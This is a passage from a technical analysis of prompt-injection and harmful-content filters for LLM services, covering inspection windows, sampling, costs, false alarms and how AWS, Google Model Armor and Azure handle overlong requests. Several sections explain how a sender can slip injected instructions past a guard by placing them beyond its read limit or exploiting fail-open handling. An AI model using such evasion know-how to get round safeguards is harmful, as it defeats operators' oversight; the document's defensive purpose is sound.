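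Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave general-purpose models numbered lists of unrelated sentences and asked which ones were toxic, offensive or hateful. In lists of 1,500 tokens with a quarter of the text harmful, Llama 3 found the most when the harmful sentences were in the first third and the fewest when they were in the last. These results match Chen's in showing good detection at the start, but differ on the end. This isn't surprising because the tasks were different, and picking out every harmful sentence is harder than giving one verdict on a whole text.

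A guard with a long window can therefore have weak spots of its own, which short windows seem to avoid. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* tested its detector, which reads 15 words at a time, on 500 documents for each of five positions. At a threshold that flagged none of the harmless documents, the detector caught 98.6% of the injections at the start, 98.8% in the middle and 99.2% at the end, a difference of three documents between the start and the end.

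For web pages, there are some data on where people put instructions to AI models. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two catalogues of internet servers, and confirmed 15,387 injected instructions. About half were in the response headers, technical fields that a server sends before the page. Many of the rest were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

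Only 236 of the instructions were visible to a person. Of these, 69% were at the top left of the page and another 14% were on the left side of the main text, while sidebars and footers had very few. That pattern would suit a filter that reads the top of each page. However, the 236 came from 34 sites, so a few site owners may account for most of the pattern. Khodayari and colleagues found their candidates by searching for about 4,000 known phrases, which would miss instructions in unusual wording.

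The top of a page may be far from the top of a request. Suppose an agent has collected ten pages of 2,000 tokens each. The eighth page starts 14,000 tokens into the collected text, and the operator's instructions and the user's question may come before all of it. A filter that read only the first 512 tokens of the request would never reach that page. One that read the first 512 tokens of each page would reach all ten, reading 5,120 tokens in total.

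There is even less evidence about the results of calls to other programs. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that agents were more likely to follow an injected instruction in the later fields of a result than in the earlier ones. If that holds generally, a filter that reads only the start of each result checks the part where agents are least likely to follow an injected instruction.

### When the sender chooses the place

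All the figures about careless senders are averages over positions. Let f(p) be the share of harmful passages at position p, and r(p) the filter's recall there. Then

Average recall = sum over all positions of f(p) × r(p)

Worst-case recall = the smallest r(p)

A sender who knows how the filter works chooses where to put the harmful content, so f(p) no longer matters and the worst case is the smallest r(p). For an early-window filter, r(p) is zero everywhere past the limit, so the worst case is zero for any request longer than the window, whether the average is 2% or 95%. Doubling the window may double the average, but the worst case stays at zero until the window covers the whole request.

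Token coverage and request coverage therefore don't predict how well a filter will work against someone who knows its limit. The limit is the same for every request, and often for every customer of the same product, so operators should expect people to learn it.

How much this lowers overall recall depends on how many harmful senders are informed. If q is their share, and they always succeed in avoiding the window, then

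Recall = (1 − q) × s × r

In the earlier example, where s × r was 85.5%, recall would fall to 77% if one harmful sender in ten were informed, and to 43% if half were. None of these studies reports a figure for q. It probably varies by type of harm, since someone seeking something seriously dangerous has more reason to study the filter than someone who is merely curious.

Designs that read everything have no fixed boundary to exploit, but their worst case can still be well below their average. The guards that read long prompts in one pass do worst when the harmful content is somewhere in the middle. The detector with 15-word windows had a worst case of 98.6%, almost the same as its average, but that test only moved the injections and didn't let anyone rewrite them to evade the detector. *Prompt Overflow*, a study from May 2026, found that guards that truncate or segment overlong prompts can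 miss instructions that take effect only in the full context.

### What the partial remedies do to the worst case

Overlap helps a filter that reads a whole request in pieces, but it doesn't help with text that the filter never reads. Without overlap, a boundary between 512-token pieces would split a randomly placed 100-token passage about 19% of the time, and an informed sender could deliberately place the passage across a boundary. With an overlap of 256 tokens, at least one piece always contains the whole passage.

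Random sampling is more useful to an operator who can't afford to read everything. The filter divides a request into n segments and reads m of them, chosen at random after the request has arrived. If one segment is harmful, the filter reads it with probability

m / n

wherever the sender has put it. A request of 20,480 tokens has 40 segments of 512, so a filter that reads four of them has a 10% chance of reading the harmful one. The average and the worst case are now the same, apart from any differences in how well the classifier does on different segments.

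If k segments are harmful, the chance of reading at least one is higher:

1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m segments from n. If ten of 40 segments are harmful, a random sample of four includes at least one of the ten 70% of the time. But if the harm shows only when two particular segments are read together, the sample includes both less than 1% of the time.

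Choosing every segment at random ignores what is known about careless senders. If most of their harmful content really is near the start, a filter that reads four random segments will usually miss it. Always reading the first segment and choosing the other three at random is a better use of the same budget. The table compares these designs for a request of 40 segments, one of them harmful, and a classifier that makes no mistakes. In the middle column, the harmful segment is the first one 91% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to be any of the others. The 91% comes from the 813 replies and is used only for illustration.

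| What the filter reads | Recall if harm is evenly placed | Recall if 91% is in the first segment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four segments | 10% | 91.7% | 0% |
| Four random segments | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| First segment and three random ones | 10% | 91.7% | 7.7% |
| All 40 segments | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under these assumptions, replacing the second, third and fourth segments with random ones doesn't lower the average catch rate, and it raises the worst case from zero to 7.7%. The average would fall if careless users often put harmful content in the second or third segment. An operator whose window spans several segments could still move part of it this way.

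A 7.7% or 10% chance of detection is far too low to protect against a single dangerous request, but it is more useful when the same person keeps sending them. At 10% per request, the filter has an 88% chance of reading a harmful segment at least once in 20 requests, and the operator could then suspend the account. The number of sampled segments also has to grow with the length of the request, or the sampled fraction, m / n, will shrink.

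Making the limit unpredictable, as Maier and colleagues planned for their network recorder, is weaker than sampling, which gives every segment a chance of being read. A filter that stops at a random point will read some passages beyond its usual limit, but none beyond the largest possible limit.

Reviewing a request later, as HaloGuard's monitoring pass does, doesn't improve the worst case for that request, because the model may already have answered it. The review helps only with the sender's next requests.

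If a service rejects every request longer than the window, an early-window filter reads everything that reaches the model, and its worst case rises from zero to its recall inside the window. Such a length cap also rejects long but harmless requests. A service can instead combine a looser cap with sampling. If requests are limited to 20 segments, reading the first and three random others gives a worst case of 15.8% instead of 7.7%.

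### A test that would settle the question

The experiment by Chen and colleagues, with five positions and eight lengths, is close to what is needed to measure recall at each position. It would have to compare early windows, random sampling and cascades with guards that read the full text, allowing each the same amount of reading. It should also include harm that depends on several passages, and report recall at the worst position as well as the average. People who know each design could then try to defeat it, since an attacker who can rewrite the text is a harder test than a fixed text moved between positions.

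Such an experiment can't show where harm occurs in real traffic. To find that out, annotators would have to read whole requests as the filter receives them, mark the earliest point where the harm is recognisable, and keep prompts, pasted documents and tool results separate. Estimating the share of harmful requests that a window covers to within five percentage points would take about 400 long harmful requests. At the earlier example's rate of one in 1,000, that means a random sample of about 400,000. An operator could narrow these down with a filter that reads whole requests, as long as annotators also checked some of the requests it cleared.

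The remaining unknown is how many senders adapt. An operator could measure this by randomly assigning groups of users different inspection limits and reviewing everyone's full requests afterwards. If senders aren't adapting, harmful passages should appear in the same places in every group. If the passages tend to start just after each group's limit, people are placing them there, and recall figures from ordinary traffic will overstate how much harmful content the filter can catch.

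## What wider inspection costs

A filter that reads the whole request leaves no unread part for an informed sender to use. Whether such a filter is practical for an operator depends on what the checks cost, how long they take and how many harmless requests they flag. These drawbacks are easiest to see on a very long request, so the example here is 200,000 tokens long, which is about 800,000 characters of English, or two ordinary novels.

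### What checking services charge

Microsoft charges for its Azure text checks by the record, a unit of up to 1,000 characters. Microsoft's *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane* counts a text of 7,500 characters as eight records. Turbo360's guide to Azure costs gives the standard rate as $0.38 per 1,000 records. *Azure Content Safety Guardrail*, part of the manual for the widely used LiteLLM gateway, has the same figure in its example. Microsoft warns that actual prices vary with the customer's agreement and the exchange rate.

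At $0.38 per 1,000 records, checking all 800 records costs about $0.30. Azure's checks accept at most 10,000 characters per call, so a filter that made only one call would check ten records, at a cost of about $0.004.

Google charges much less. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* lists a price of $0.10 per million tokens after the first two million each month, or $0.02 for the whole request. Amazon's price is in between. It cut the price of its content filters to $0.15 per 1,000 text units in December 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). If a text unit is 1,000 characters, the request would cost $0.12, or twice that with the filter for forbidden topics, which is charged separately. For Europe, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists about €0.26 per 1,000 units, or €0.21 for the request.

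Azure charges $1.52 per million tokens of English, Amazon charges $0.60 at its US rate, and Google charges $0.10. The three services check for somewhat different things, so the cheapest isn't necessarily the best value.

Sending the same request to a leading model costs $1.60. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, and Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* reports the same price for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's model for the hardest projects. A 400-token reply from either would add less than two cents. At the prices in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), the request would cost $0.40 with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon until the end of November 2026 and $0.80 after that.

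The table compares several ways of checking the request with the $1.60 for the model.

| Design | Service | Cost of the check | Share of the model's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening only | Azure, first 10,000 characters | $0.004 | 0.2% |
| Everything in pieces | Azure | $0.30 | 19% |
| Everything in pieces | Amazon, one filter | $0.12 | 7.5% |
| Everything in pieces | Google | $0.02 | 1.3% |
| In order, stopping at harm found halfway | Azure | $0.15 | 9.5% |
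| Cascade | Google on everything, Azure on 5% of requests | $0.035 on average | 2.2% |

Stopping early saves money only on harmful requests. LiteLLM never sends the pieces after a flagged one, so Azure doesn't bill for them, but a harmless request still costs the full $0.30. A streaming monitor reads far less text, because a 400-token reply fills only two records. If a gateway sent that reply to Azure in eight batches of 50 tokens, each batch would count as a full record and the reply would cost $0.003.

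The same rounding makes it more expensive to inspect a long request in small pieces. A 512-token piece has about 2,048 characters and counts as three records, so splitting the request into 391 such pieces raises Azure's charge from $0.30 to about $0.45. Overlapping the pieces by half would roughly double the higher charge.

All these prices are proportional to length, so the shares in the table also hold for shorter requests, except in the first row. An average OpenRouter prompt of 6,000 tokens costs about $0.009 to check with Azure and $0.048 to send to Fable 5.2. An operator who already pays for a leading model could have Google check everything for about 1% more, which makes price a weak reason to read only the opening.

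Blocking a request before it reaches the model saves the model's fee, but the savings rarely cover the cost of the checks. Azure's check would have to block almost one request in five to pay for itself, and Google's would have to block one in 80. Harmful requests are much rarer than that on most services.

### When the check costs more than the model

A shop's assistant probably doesn't need a leading model, and small models' prices have fallen very quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and cut the price to $0.20 in July (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, launched in September at $0.10 (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). The price of sending 200,000 tokens to OpenAI's cheapest model in this line fell from $0.20 to $0.02 in three months.

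Azure's check cost one and a half times as much as the model in June and 15 times as much in September, although the check's own price did not change. Google's check now costs the same as GPT-6 Luna. Checking services have also become cheaper, but more slowly than models. *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023) listed a starting price of $0.75 per 1,000 records, so Azure's price has roughly halved in three years.

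An operator can reduce the cost by reading less or by using a cheap language model as the guard. Anthropic recommends Claude Haiku 5.5 for classification and other simple tasks. It charges $0.10 per million tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 per million for longer ones. Reading the request in one pass would cost $0.10, while splitting it into three pieces, each below the threshold, would cost about $0.02, plus a little for repeating the instructions. If the review can wait until after the model has answered, Anthropic's batch service would halve the cost. Haiku's accuracy as a guard is a separate question, although guards that read long texts in pieces have mostly done better than guards that read them whole.

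Some leading models also cost more per token for long prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 per million input tokens for that model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, and double that for prompts over 272,000 tokens. At that higher rate, the check is a smaller share of the bill.

Long conversations change the comparison more than long documents do. Suppose a user pastes in the 200,000-token text and asks ten more questions about it in quick succession. The application resends the text each time, but the provider can cache a processed copy and charge much less for reusing it. With Fable 5.2, the first request costs $2.00, including storing the copy, and each later one costs $0.04, so the total is $2.40. A filter that sent the entire conversation to Azure at every turn would cost about $3.34, because neither Microsoft nor Google lists a discount for text the service has already checked.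 A filter that checked each message only once would cost little more than $0.30.

An operator can avoid most of the cost of inspecting a long conversation by having the filter read every message just once. The operator then has to track which messages the filter has cleared, and the filter can't read old and new messages together.

### How long the checks take

Azure accepts at most 10,000 characters per call, so the 200,000-token request takes 80 calls. If each takes 100 milliseconds (an assumed figure) and the gateway makes them one after another, the user waits 8 seconds before the model starts. If the gateway makes all 80 at once, the wait is about as long as a single call.

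API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes how the company's AISIX gateway checks prompts. The gateway splits any text over 10,000 characters into chunks rather than truncating it. It sends each chunk to Azure in a separate call and waits for the answer before sending the next. There is no upper limit on the number of chunks or the total time.

The operator can set a time limit for each call. In API7's example the limit is 3 seconds, so the 80 calls could take nearly four minutes without any of them timing out. By default the gateway blocks a request if any call fails or times out. If one call in 1,000 failed, about 7.7% of requests this long would be blocked for reasons unrelated to their content. API7 also offers a second check, for categories such as hate and violence, which splits text in the same way and needs another 80 calls. This check can be set to skip the part of the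 conversation the model has already answered, so it would inspect a long document pasted at the start only once.

Sequential calls can save money because the gateway can stop checking once it finds something harmful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the harm is halfway through on average, this saves 0.05% of the checking bill. That hardly justifies an eight-second wait on every long harmless request. A more practical reason to avoid 80 simultaneous calls is that the checking service may limit how many it accepts at once.

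Parallel calls also take slightly longer than one call, because the gateway has to wait for the slowest. Suppose 99 calls in 100 take 100 milliseconds and the other takes a full second. A short request would hit a slow call 1% of the time, but a request that needs 80 calls would hit at least one 55% of the time:

1 − 0.99^80 ≈ 0.55

The typical wait for a very long request would then be a second, which is still far better than 8.

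The 100 milliseconds would vary with the guard, the hardware and the distance to the service. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* timed guards in a project with Nvidia, which makes several of them. Each guard classified 450 short prompts, one at a time. Artificial Analysis timed all but one of the guards on the machine that ran them, so those results exclude network travel and queueing. The results are useful for comparing guards, but an operator who sends 10,000-character chunks to an outside service should expect longer times. StreamGuard's times of a few milliseconds don't show how long such a chunk would take either, because each of its verdicts covered only one more token.

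Artificial Analysis calls a guard "a tax on every request", but adds that an operator can often hide the time an input check takes by running the check alongside the model. The time available depends on the model. Cloudflare (2025), looking for ways to recognise AI services among its customers' websites, found that most services backed by language models took more than a second to respond, while most others took less. Adding 100 milliseconds to a response that takes over a second lengthens it by less than a tenth. An 8-second check would be much harder to hide, but an operator could use a gateway that makes its calls in parallel instead of leaving most of the text unread.

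### How false alarms add up

Suppose a filter blocks a request when any segment looks harmful. If the classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless segments, and its mistakes are independent, the share of harmless requests with n segments that the filter flags is

P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

A filter that flags 0.1% of segments and reads all 391 segments of 512 tokens in a request would flag 1 − 0.999^391, or about 32%, of such requests. If it read only the first segment, it would flag 0.1% of them. The table shows how quickly this share grows as the filter reads more segments.

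| Wrong flags per segment | One segment | 12 segments (6,000 tokens) | 391 segments (200,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 11% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 32% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.12% | 3.8% |
| 0.0026% | 0.0026% | 0.03% | 1.0% |

The first row is close to a real case, since Groq reports a 1% false-alarm rate for the larger Prompt Guard model. If that rate held for every segment and the errors were independent, a filter that ran this model on the whole request would flag practically every harmless text of this length. Expense and delay are fairly easy to reduce, so false alarms are probably the strongest practical argument against reading long requests in full.

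Independence is a pessimistic assumption, though. The segments of a request come from the same text, and whatever confuses the classifier in one of them will often confuse it in others. A crime novel may set off a dozen false alarms while a tax manual sets off none. Clustering matters because a filter can block a request only once, however many of its segments it flags:

Share of requests flagged = (average false alarms per request) / (average false alarms per flagged request)

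At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per segment, the 391 segments produce 0.39 false alarms per request on average. If the errors are independent, each flagged request has about 1.2 false alarms on average, so 32% of requests are flagged. If each flagged request had ten false alarms, only 3.9% would be flagged. If the classifier flagged either every segment of a request or none, the share would fall to 0.1%, the same as for a single segment.

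An operator can estimate how often its filter wrongly flags text by counting the flagged segments in a sample of harmless long requests. The drawback of clustering is that these false flags affect the same people each time. A novelist who writes about murder could find most of her chapters blocked, even though the overall rate looked acceptable.

The operator can also raise the score at which the filter flags a segment. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 1% for 391 independent segments, the rate per segment must fall to about 0.0026%, or one in 39,000. Checking that a filter meets this target requires a large test, because even 390,000 harmless segments would produce only about ten false alarms.

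A stricter threshold also misses more harm. Suppose the scores of harmless segments follow a bell curve, and those of harmful segments follow the same curve shifted upwards by five standard deviations. A threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless segments would catch 97% of the harmful ones. One that wrongly flags only 0.0026% would catch 83%. The actual loss depends on how well the classifier separates the two groups, and it may be small for some classifiers, such as the email detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*.

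Applying the same strict threshold to every request would also make the filter miss more harm in short messages, where false alarms were never a problem. Raising the threshold with the number of segments, as that study recommends, makes more sense. Another option is to keep the looser threshold and pass flagged segments to a heavier classifier. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per segment, that classifier would read an average of only about 200 tokens of a harmless 200,000-token request, though it might need some of the surrounding text to recognise that a segment comes from a novel.

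### Cloudflare's change of December 2025

In December 2025, Cloudflare tried at short notice to widen the inspection window of its web application firewall across its whole network. Until then, the firewall had buffered at most 128 kilobytes of each request for Enterprise customers and less for those on other plans.

That week, researchers disclosed a serious vulnerability in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. An attacker could use it to run code on a site's server. Sites built this way commonly accept request bodies of up to 1 megabyte, so an attack could lie beyond the part the firewall inspected. Cloudflare's *Increased WAF payload limit for all plans* (2025) announced a new limit of 1 megabyte for everyone on 5 December. In English text, the old Enterprise limit was about 32,000 tokens and the new one about 250,000. The new limit would cover all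 of the 200,000-token request in this section's example, up from 16%.

Cloudflare rolled out the larger buffer gradually. During the rollout, its engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules didn't support the new size (Cloudflare, 2025). Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off. They made this change through a different system, which sends new settings to every server within seconds.

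Switching off the tool exposed a bug that had been in an older version of Cloudflare's proxy for years. The proxy skipped the test rules as instructed, then looked for their results, found none and returned an error instead of the website. The outage began at 08:47 UTC and lasted about 25 minutes. It affected customers who used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's standard set of rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. A newer version of the proxy, written in a language that prevents this type of error, kept working.

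The outage was connected to the larger buffer only because the testing tool couldn't handle the new size. The buffer didn't cause the outage, so the outage shouldn't count as a cost of reading more. A wider window has to work with everything else that processes the same text, and an operator in a hurry may find out late that it doesn't.

According to Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025), the larger limit led to a surge in false positives that affected customers' traffic. The false positives were most noticeable in Cloudflare's standard rules and in its version of a widely used set from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for web security. Cloudflare returned Enterprise customers to 128 kilobytes and let anyone on a paid plan ask support for 1 megabyte. Sites on the free plan kept the 1-megabyte limit, so by default the firewall reads eight times as much of a long request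 to a free site as of one to an Enterprise site.

### How far the firewall's experience applies to language

The surge in false alarms is evidence that a filter that works well on openings can do badly on the rest of the same requests. For any request within the old limit, the firewall inspected the same text before and after the change, so the new false alarms must have come from longer requests. But Cloudflare published no rates, and the surge could have had two causes. The rules were applied to more text, which gave them more chances to raise a false alarm, as in the formula. The later part of a long request may also be a different kind of text, such as an uploaded file, for which nobody had adjusted the rules.

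Both causes could affect a language classifier that reads in pieces. Each piece gives it another chance to make a mistake, and if the operator set its threshold by testing it on typed questions, it may behave differently on the appendix of a report. The size of the effect may differ from that in web filters, though. Many web-attack rules look for character sequences typical of attack code, which a large file can contain by accident. A classifier trained on meaning should be less likely to flag stray symbols, but more likely to flag a thriller or a medical textbook.

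The comparison fits guards that read a long text in a single pass much less well. A firewall rule that matches a suspicious sequence will match it however much harmless text surrounds it. Adding harmless text made most of the guards that Chen and colleagues tested miss more harm, rather than raise more false alarms. An operator who widened the window of such a guard might see no surge in false alarms and conclude that the change had gone well, even though the guard was missing most of the harm.

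Cloudflare had to act within days because attackers could already use the vulnerability. An operator widening a window under less time pressure can first run the filter on real traffic without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did for a month with its cascade. Reviewing the flags beyond the old limit would show how many are false. To measure what the filter misses, the operator would also have to insert known harmful passages beyond that limit in copies of long requests and count how many it catches.

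## What happens to the part that is not read

Some requests will be longer than any inspection window an operator sets. A checking service can read the part that fits and return an ordinary verdict, so nobody learns that the rest went unread. It can instead add a warning to the verdict, return an error in place of a verdict, or block the request because of its length. The operator can also send the long text for a fuller review, usually by splitting it into pieces.

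### The case for each choice

Passing long texts silently is defensible because nearly all of them are harmless, the user notices nothing, and a filter on the reply may still catch some of the harm. It is a sensible default for a firewall in front of an ordinary website, where a large request is usually an upload such as a photo. The drawback on an AI service is that the operator's records don't show whether the filter read all of a request or 1% of it.

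A warning lets an application's developers decide how much the unread part matters. They might accept the risk in a tool that summarises public reports but not in an agent that can make payments. But someone has to write the code that acts on the warning, as they do with Envoy's marker for partial bodies.

An error is harder to overlook because the application receives no verdict. But if the developers tested only short prompts, a customer who submits a long contract may be the first to encounter the error.

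Blocking requests over the length limit keeps unread text away from the model without relying on the application to do anything. It also stops every harmless contract, manuscript and medical record over the limit, so for these long requests both the recall and the false positive rate are 100%.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. In both the harmful and harmless groups, a tenth of the requests have 40 segments of 512 tokens, and the rest fit in one segment. Half of the long harmful requests are recognisable as harmful from their openings. When harm is recognisable in the text the classifier reads, the classifier catches it 90% of the time. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless segments, and its errors are independent.

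| Treatment of long requests | Harmful requests stopped (of 100) | Harmless requests stopped (of 99,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass after reading the opening | 85.5 | 100 |
| Block | 91 | 10,080 |
| Read in full | 90 | 480 |

Blocking long requests stops one more harmful request than reading them in full does, but it also stops about 9,600 more harmless ones. That makes it a bad choice for most services, though it might suit one where long requests are rare. Reading them in full is better, but the filter would have to read about five times as much text as before, because long requests contain over 80% of the text in this example.

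### AWS's firewall

AWS's web firewall inspects a request's body only up to a limit, which depends on the service it protects. AWS's *Body* gives the limit as 8 kilobytes (8,192 bytes) for load balancers, which spread traffic over several servers, and for AppSync, a service that connects apps to data. For several other services the default is 16 kilobytes, and customers can raise it in 16-kilobyte steps up to 64. Most of those services also had an 8-kilobyte limit until AWS (2024) raised it. The larger limits now apply to AWS's gateway for AI agents too.

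In English, 8,192 bytes is about 2,000 tokens, or 1,500 words. In Chinese it is about 2,700 characters. Prompts at OpenRouter recently averaged 6,000 tokens. At that average, a firewall with this limit can read at most about a third of the text, and one with the 16-kilobyte default can read at most about two thirds. The 64-kilobyte maximum is about 16,000 tokens, which is less than many programming requests contain.

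When the firewall allows a request, the whole body goes through, including the part beyond the limit. For each rule that inspects the body, the customer chooses one of three settings for oversize requests:

- Continue applies the rule to the part that fits.
- Match treats the request as if it had matched the rule, whatever it contains.
- No match treats the request as if it had not matched, and the firewall moves on to the remaining rules.

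AWS requires customers who use its web console to pick one of these. If they configure the firewall another way, the default is Continue, which silently lets unread text through unless another rule stops the request.

The effect of Match depends on whether the rule blocks or allows requests. If a rule blocks requests that contain attack code, Match makes it block every oversize request as well. But some customers set up the firewall to block everything except what a rule allows. Match would then let every oversize request in, so these customers need No match to keep them out.

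Customers also use ready-made rules that they can't edit, and these may not handle oversize requests as the customer would like. AWS therefore suggests placing a separate size rule ahead of them. AWS's own standard set includes a rule that blocks any body over 8 kilobytes. AWS warns that this rule may block legitimate requests, and describes how to set it to only count them at first, then make an exception where needed, such as for a file upload page. Large files uploaded there can then get through with only their opening read.

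A chat service would run into this rule quickly, even without long documents. Suppose the shop's instructions take up 1,024 bytes, each question has 30 tokens and each answer has 400. Every exchange adds about 1,720 bytes to the conversation the application resends, so the request exceeds 8,192 bytes by the customer's sixth question at the latest. With the size rule on, the firewall would then block a harmless question about shoes. With Continue, it would let the question through without having read it.

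### How Google's Model Armor changed

Google Cloud's checking service, Model Armor, used to pass long texts without a warning but now adds one. In mid-2025, its filter for prompt injections and jailbreaks had a limit of 2,000 tokens. Google Cloud wrote in an overview at the time that detection became less accurate for longer texts "but no error is returned".

According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, the limit for the injection filter rose to 10,000 tokens on 28 July 2025, and the service began to return a "skipped" result when a text was too long and the filter had found nothing in it. The limit rose to 65,536 tokens on 25 August 2026. A 20,000-token request to a coding assistant would have been ten times the limit in June 2025 and twice the limit that August, but it now fits.

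The two sources agree on the limit for Model Armor's injection filter in mid-2025 but disagree on the limits for its other filters. The release note of 28 May 2025 gives 2,000 tokens for all of the others. The overview gives 10,000 for the filters that look for child sexual abuse material and for content such as hate speech, and 130,000 for the one that looks for personal data. The overview is undated, but it lists spreadsheet formats that Google added on 8 June and still has the old injection limit, so it probably dates from between 8 June and 28 July. Google may have raised the other limits after the May note, or the note may have given only the length that every filter could handle.

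Most of the filters now have a 65,536-token limit, but the personal data filter still accepts about 130,000 tokens. A filter that finds something in an overlong text reports a match as usual. If it finds nothing, Google Cloud returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED with a message that the text exceeded the token limit. For a text within the limit, it would return NO_MATCH_FOUND.

### Why a skipped check can still let text through

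The "skipped" result offers protection only if the application acts on it. The simplest code for using Model Armor blocks a text if the result is "match" and passes it otherwise. Such an application still fails open on every long text in which the filter finds nothing, as it did before Google introduced the new result.

The format of the response makes it easy to mistake skipped text for text that passed. According to Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult*, the overall match state has only two values in use, "match found" and "no match found". Text that a filter skipped would presumably come back as "no match found", which Google explains as meaning that the input passed all filters. A separate field shows whether the filters ran. It is SUCCESS if they all did, PARTIAL if some were skipped or failed, and FAILURE if all were.

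Suppose a user pastes in a 100,000-token report that contains no personal data but has an injection on the last page. The personal data filter can read the whole report and correctly finds nothing. The injection filter can read at most two thirds of it, finds nothing there and reports that it was skipped. The overall state is "no match found", and the separate field is PARTIAL. An application that reads only the overall state sends the report to the model.

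A safer application would treat a text as clean only if the overall state is "no match found" and the separate field is SUCCESS. Anything else would be blocked or sent to a fuller review. At the current limit, a 200,000-token request would need to be split into only four pieces. Requiring SUCCESS is also more reliable when names change. The new result is SKIP_DETECTION in the July 2025 note but EXECUTION_SKIPPED in the current documentation, so an application that looked for one name could miss the other.

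An application that blocks only matches and ignores skipped results can even let through a text in which a filter found something. In September 2026 Google introduced exclusion rules, lists of words and patterns that an operator can use to suppress false alarms. Model Armor checks only about the first 130,000 tokens of a text against these rules. If the text is longer and a filter detects something that the rules don't cover in that part, they might still cover it further on, so Model Armor returns "skipped" instead of "match". Google presents this as a precaution, but it works as one only if the application holds back skipped texts.

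This scheme does not cover every limit. Model Armor checks only the first 256 web addresses in a text for malicious links, and the skipped results Google documents concern text length, not the number of links. A bibliography with 300 links might therefore pass with 44 unchecked and no warning. Model Armor does not scan files over 4 megabytes. The LiteLLM gateway blocks such files if the operator has set it to fail closed on errors, on the grounds that its users would probably rather stop a real document than forward it unscanned.

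An application can avoid Model Armor's token limit by streaming text to it in chunks, a feature Google made generally available in July 2026. This works only in real-time mode, which accepts any number of tokens, because buffered mode keeps the usual limits. Real-time streaming leaves no text unread, though the filter may still fail to connect passages that are far apart.

### Azure's error message

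Microsoft's Prompt Shields, the part of Azure's checking service that looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections, rejects text that is too long instead of checking only part of it. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives a limit of 10,000 characters for the prompt, or about 2,500 tokens of English, and another 10,000 for up to five attached documents combined. Anything longer produces an error, according to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, which describes the preview version, so the caller has to split the text.

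Several gateways do this for their customers, including LiteLLM and API7's AISIX. TrueFoundry's gateway splits the text into pieces of at most 9,500 characters, leaving some room because Azure counts characters slightly differently. It cuts between paragraphs where it can, then at line breaks, sentence ends and spaces, and cuts through a word only as a last resort. The pieces don't overlap, so a cut can still split an injection.

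The gateway checks up to ten pieces at once and blocks the request if Azure detects an attack in any of them. A 200,000-token request would take at least 85 pieces, or nine rounds of calls. The cap of ten prevents one huge request from using up all the calls that Azure allows.

The operator or its gateway must therefore do most of the work of reading long texts, which is the main argument against Azure's approach. In its favour, an application can't mistake an error for a clean result unless its code discards errors. The table compares Azure's behaviour with that of the others, with limits given in tokens of English.

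| Behaviour | Example | Limit | If the application does nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass silently | AWS's firewall, set to Continue | 2,000 to 16,000 | Unread text reaches the model |
| Pass with a warning | Model Armor's injection filter | 65,536 | Unread text reaches the model |
| Return an error | Azure's Prompt Shields | 2,500 | The outcome depends on how it handles errors |
| Block | AWS's firewall, with Match on a blocking rule | 2,000 to 16,000 | Harmless long requests fail too |

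### When the checker itself fails

A check may produce no verdict because the text is too long, as in the third row, but also because the service is down or too slow. Most of the gateways discussed here fail closed in the latter case. API7 says it does so by default because the gateway should never release a request just because a check didn't run, but operators who care more about availability can change the setting. LiteLLM's connection to a checking service from Palo Alto Networks also defaults to "block", with "allow" as the alternative (*PANW Prisma AIRS*). Apache APISIX blocks a streamed reply that it can't put together for scanning, unless the operator has chosen to fail open, in which case it passes the reply unscanned and logs a warning.

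A library from the security company Mend has the opposite default. If a check fails to run, the application carries on and the result records the failure. A strict mode raises an error instead, which the application can use to block the request. If a developer combined the default with a service that rejects long texts, as Azure's does, every long prompt would go through unread.

An operator might reasonably let requests through when the filter is down but still refuse those too long for it to read in full. An outage affects harmful and harmless requests alike, and few senders can cause one or know when it happens. Failing open for ten minutes a month exposes the service to any harmful requests that arrive in those ten minutes. Senders choose how long their requests are, so failing open on long texts leaves a permanent gap that anyone who knows about it can use.

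A single setting for all failures makes that policy hard to carry out. API7's setting, for instance, applies both when a check fails and when the gateway can't extract any text to scan from a request. An operator who chose to fail open because of outages would also let through requests the gateway couldn't read.

Failing closed blocks little traffic when the limit is far above the usual length. API7's *Rolling Out AI Gateway Guardrails* describes a reply buffer that holds 262,144 bytes by default and fails closed when a reply exceeds it. In English that is about 65,000 tokens, more than 160 times the recent average reply at OpenRouter, so the rule will rarely affect an ordinary answer. Model Armor's newest limit, 65,536 tokens, is similar. If prompts average 6,000 tokens, at most 9% can exceed it, and the real share is probably far smaller. With an 8-kilobyte limit, failing closed could stop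 a large part of the traffic.

### What the operator needs to record

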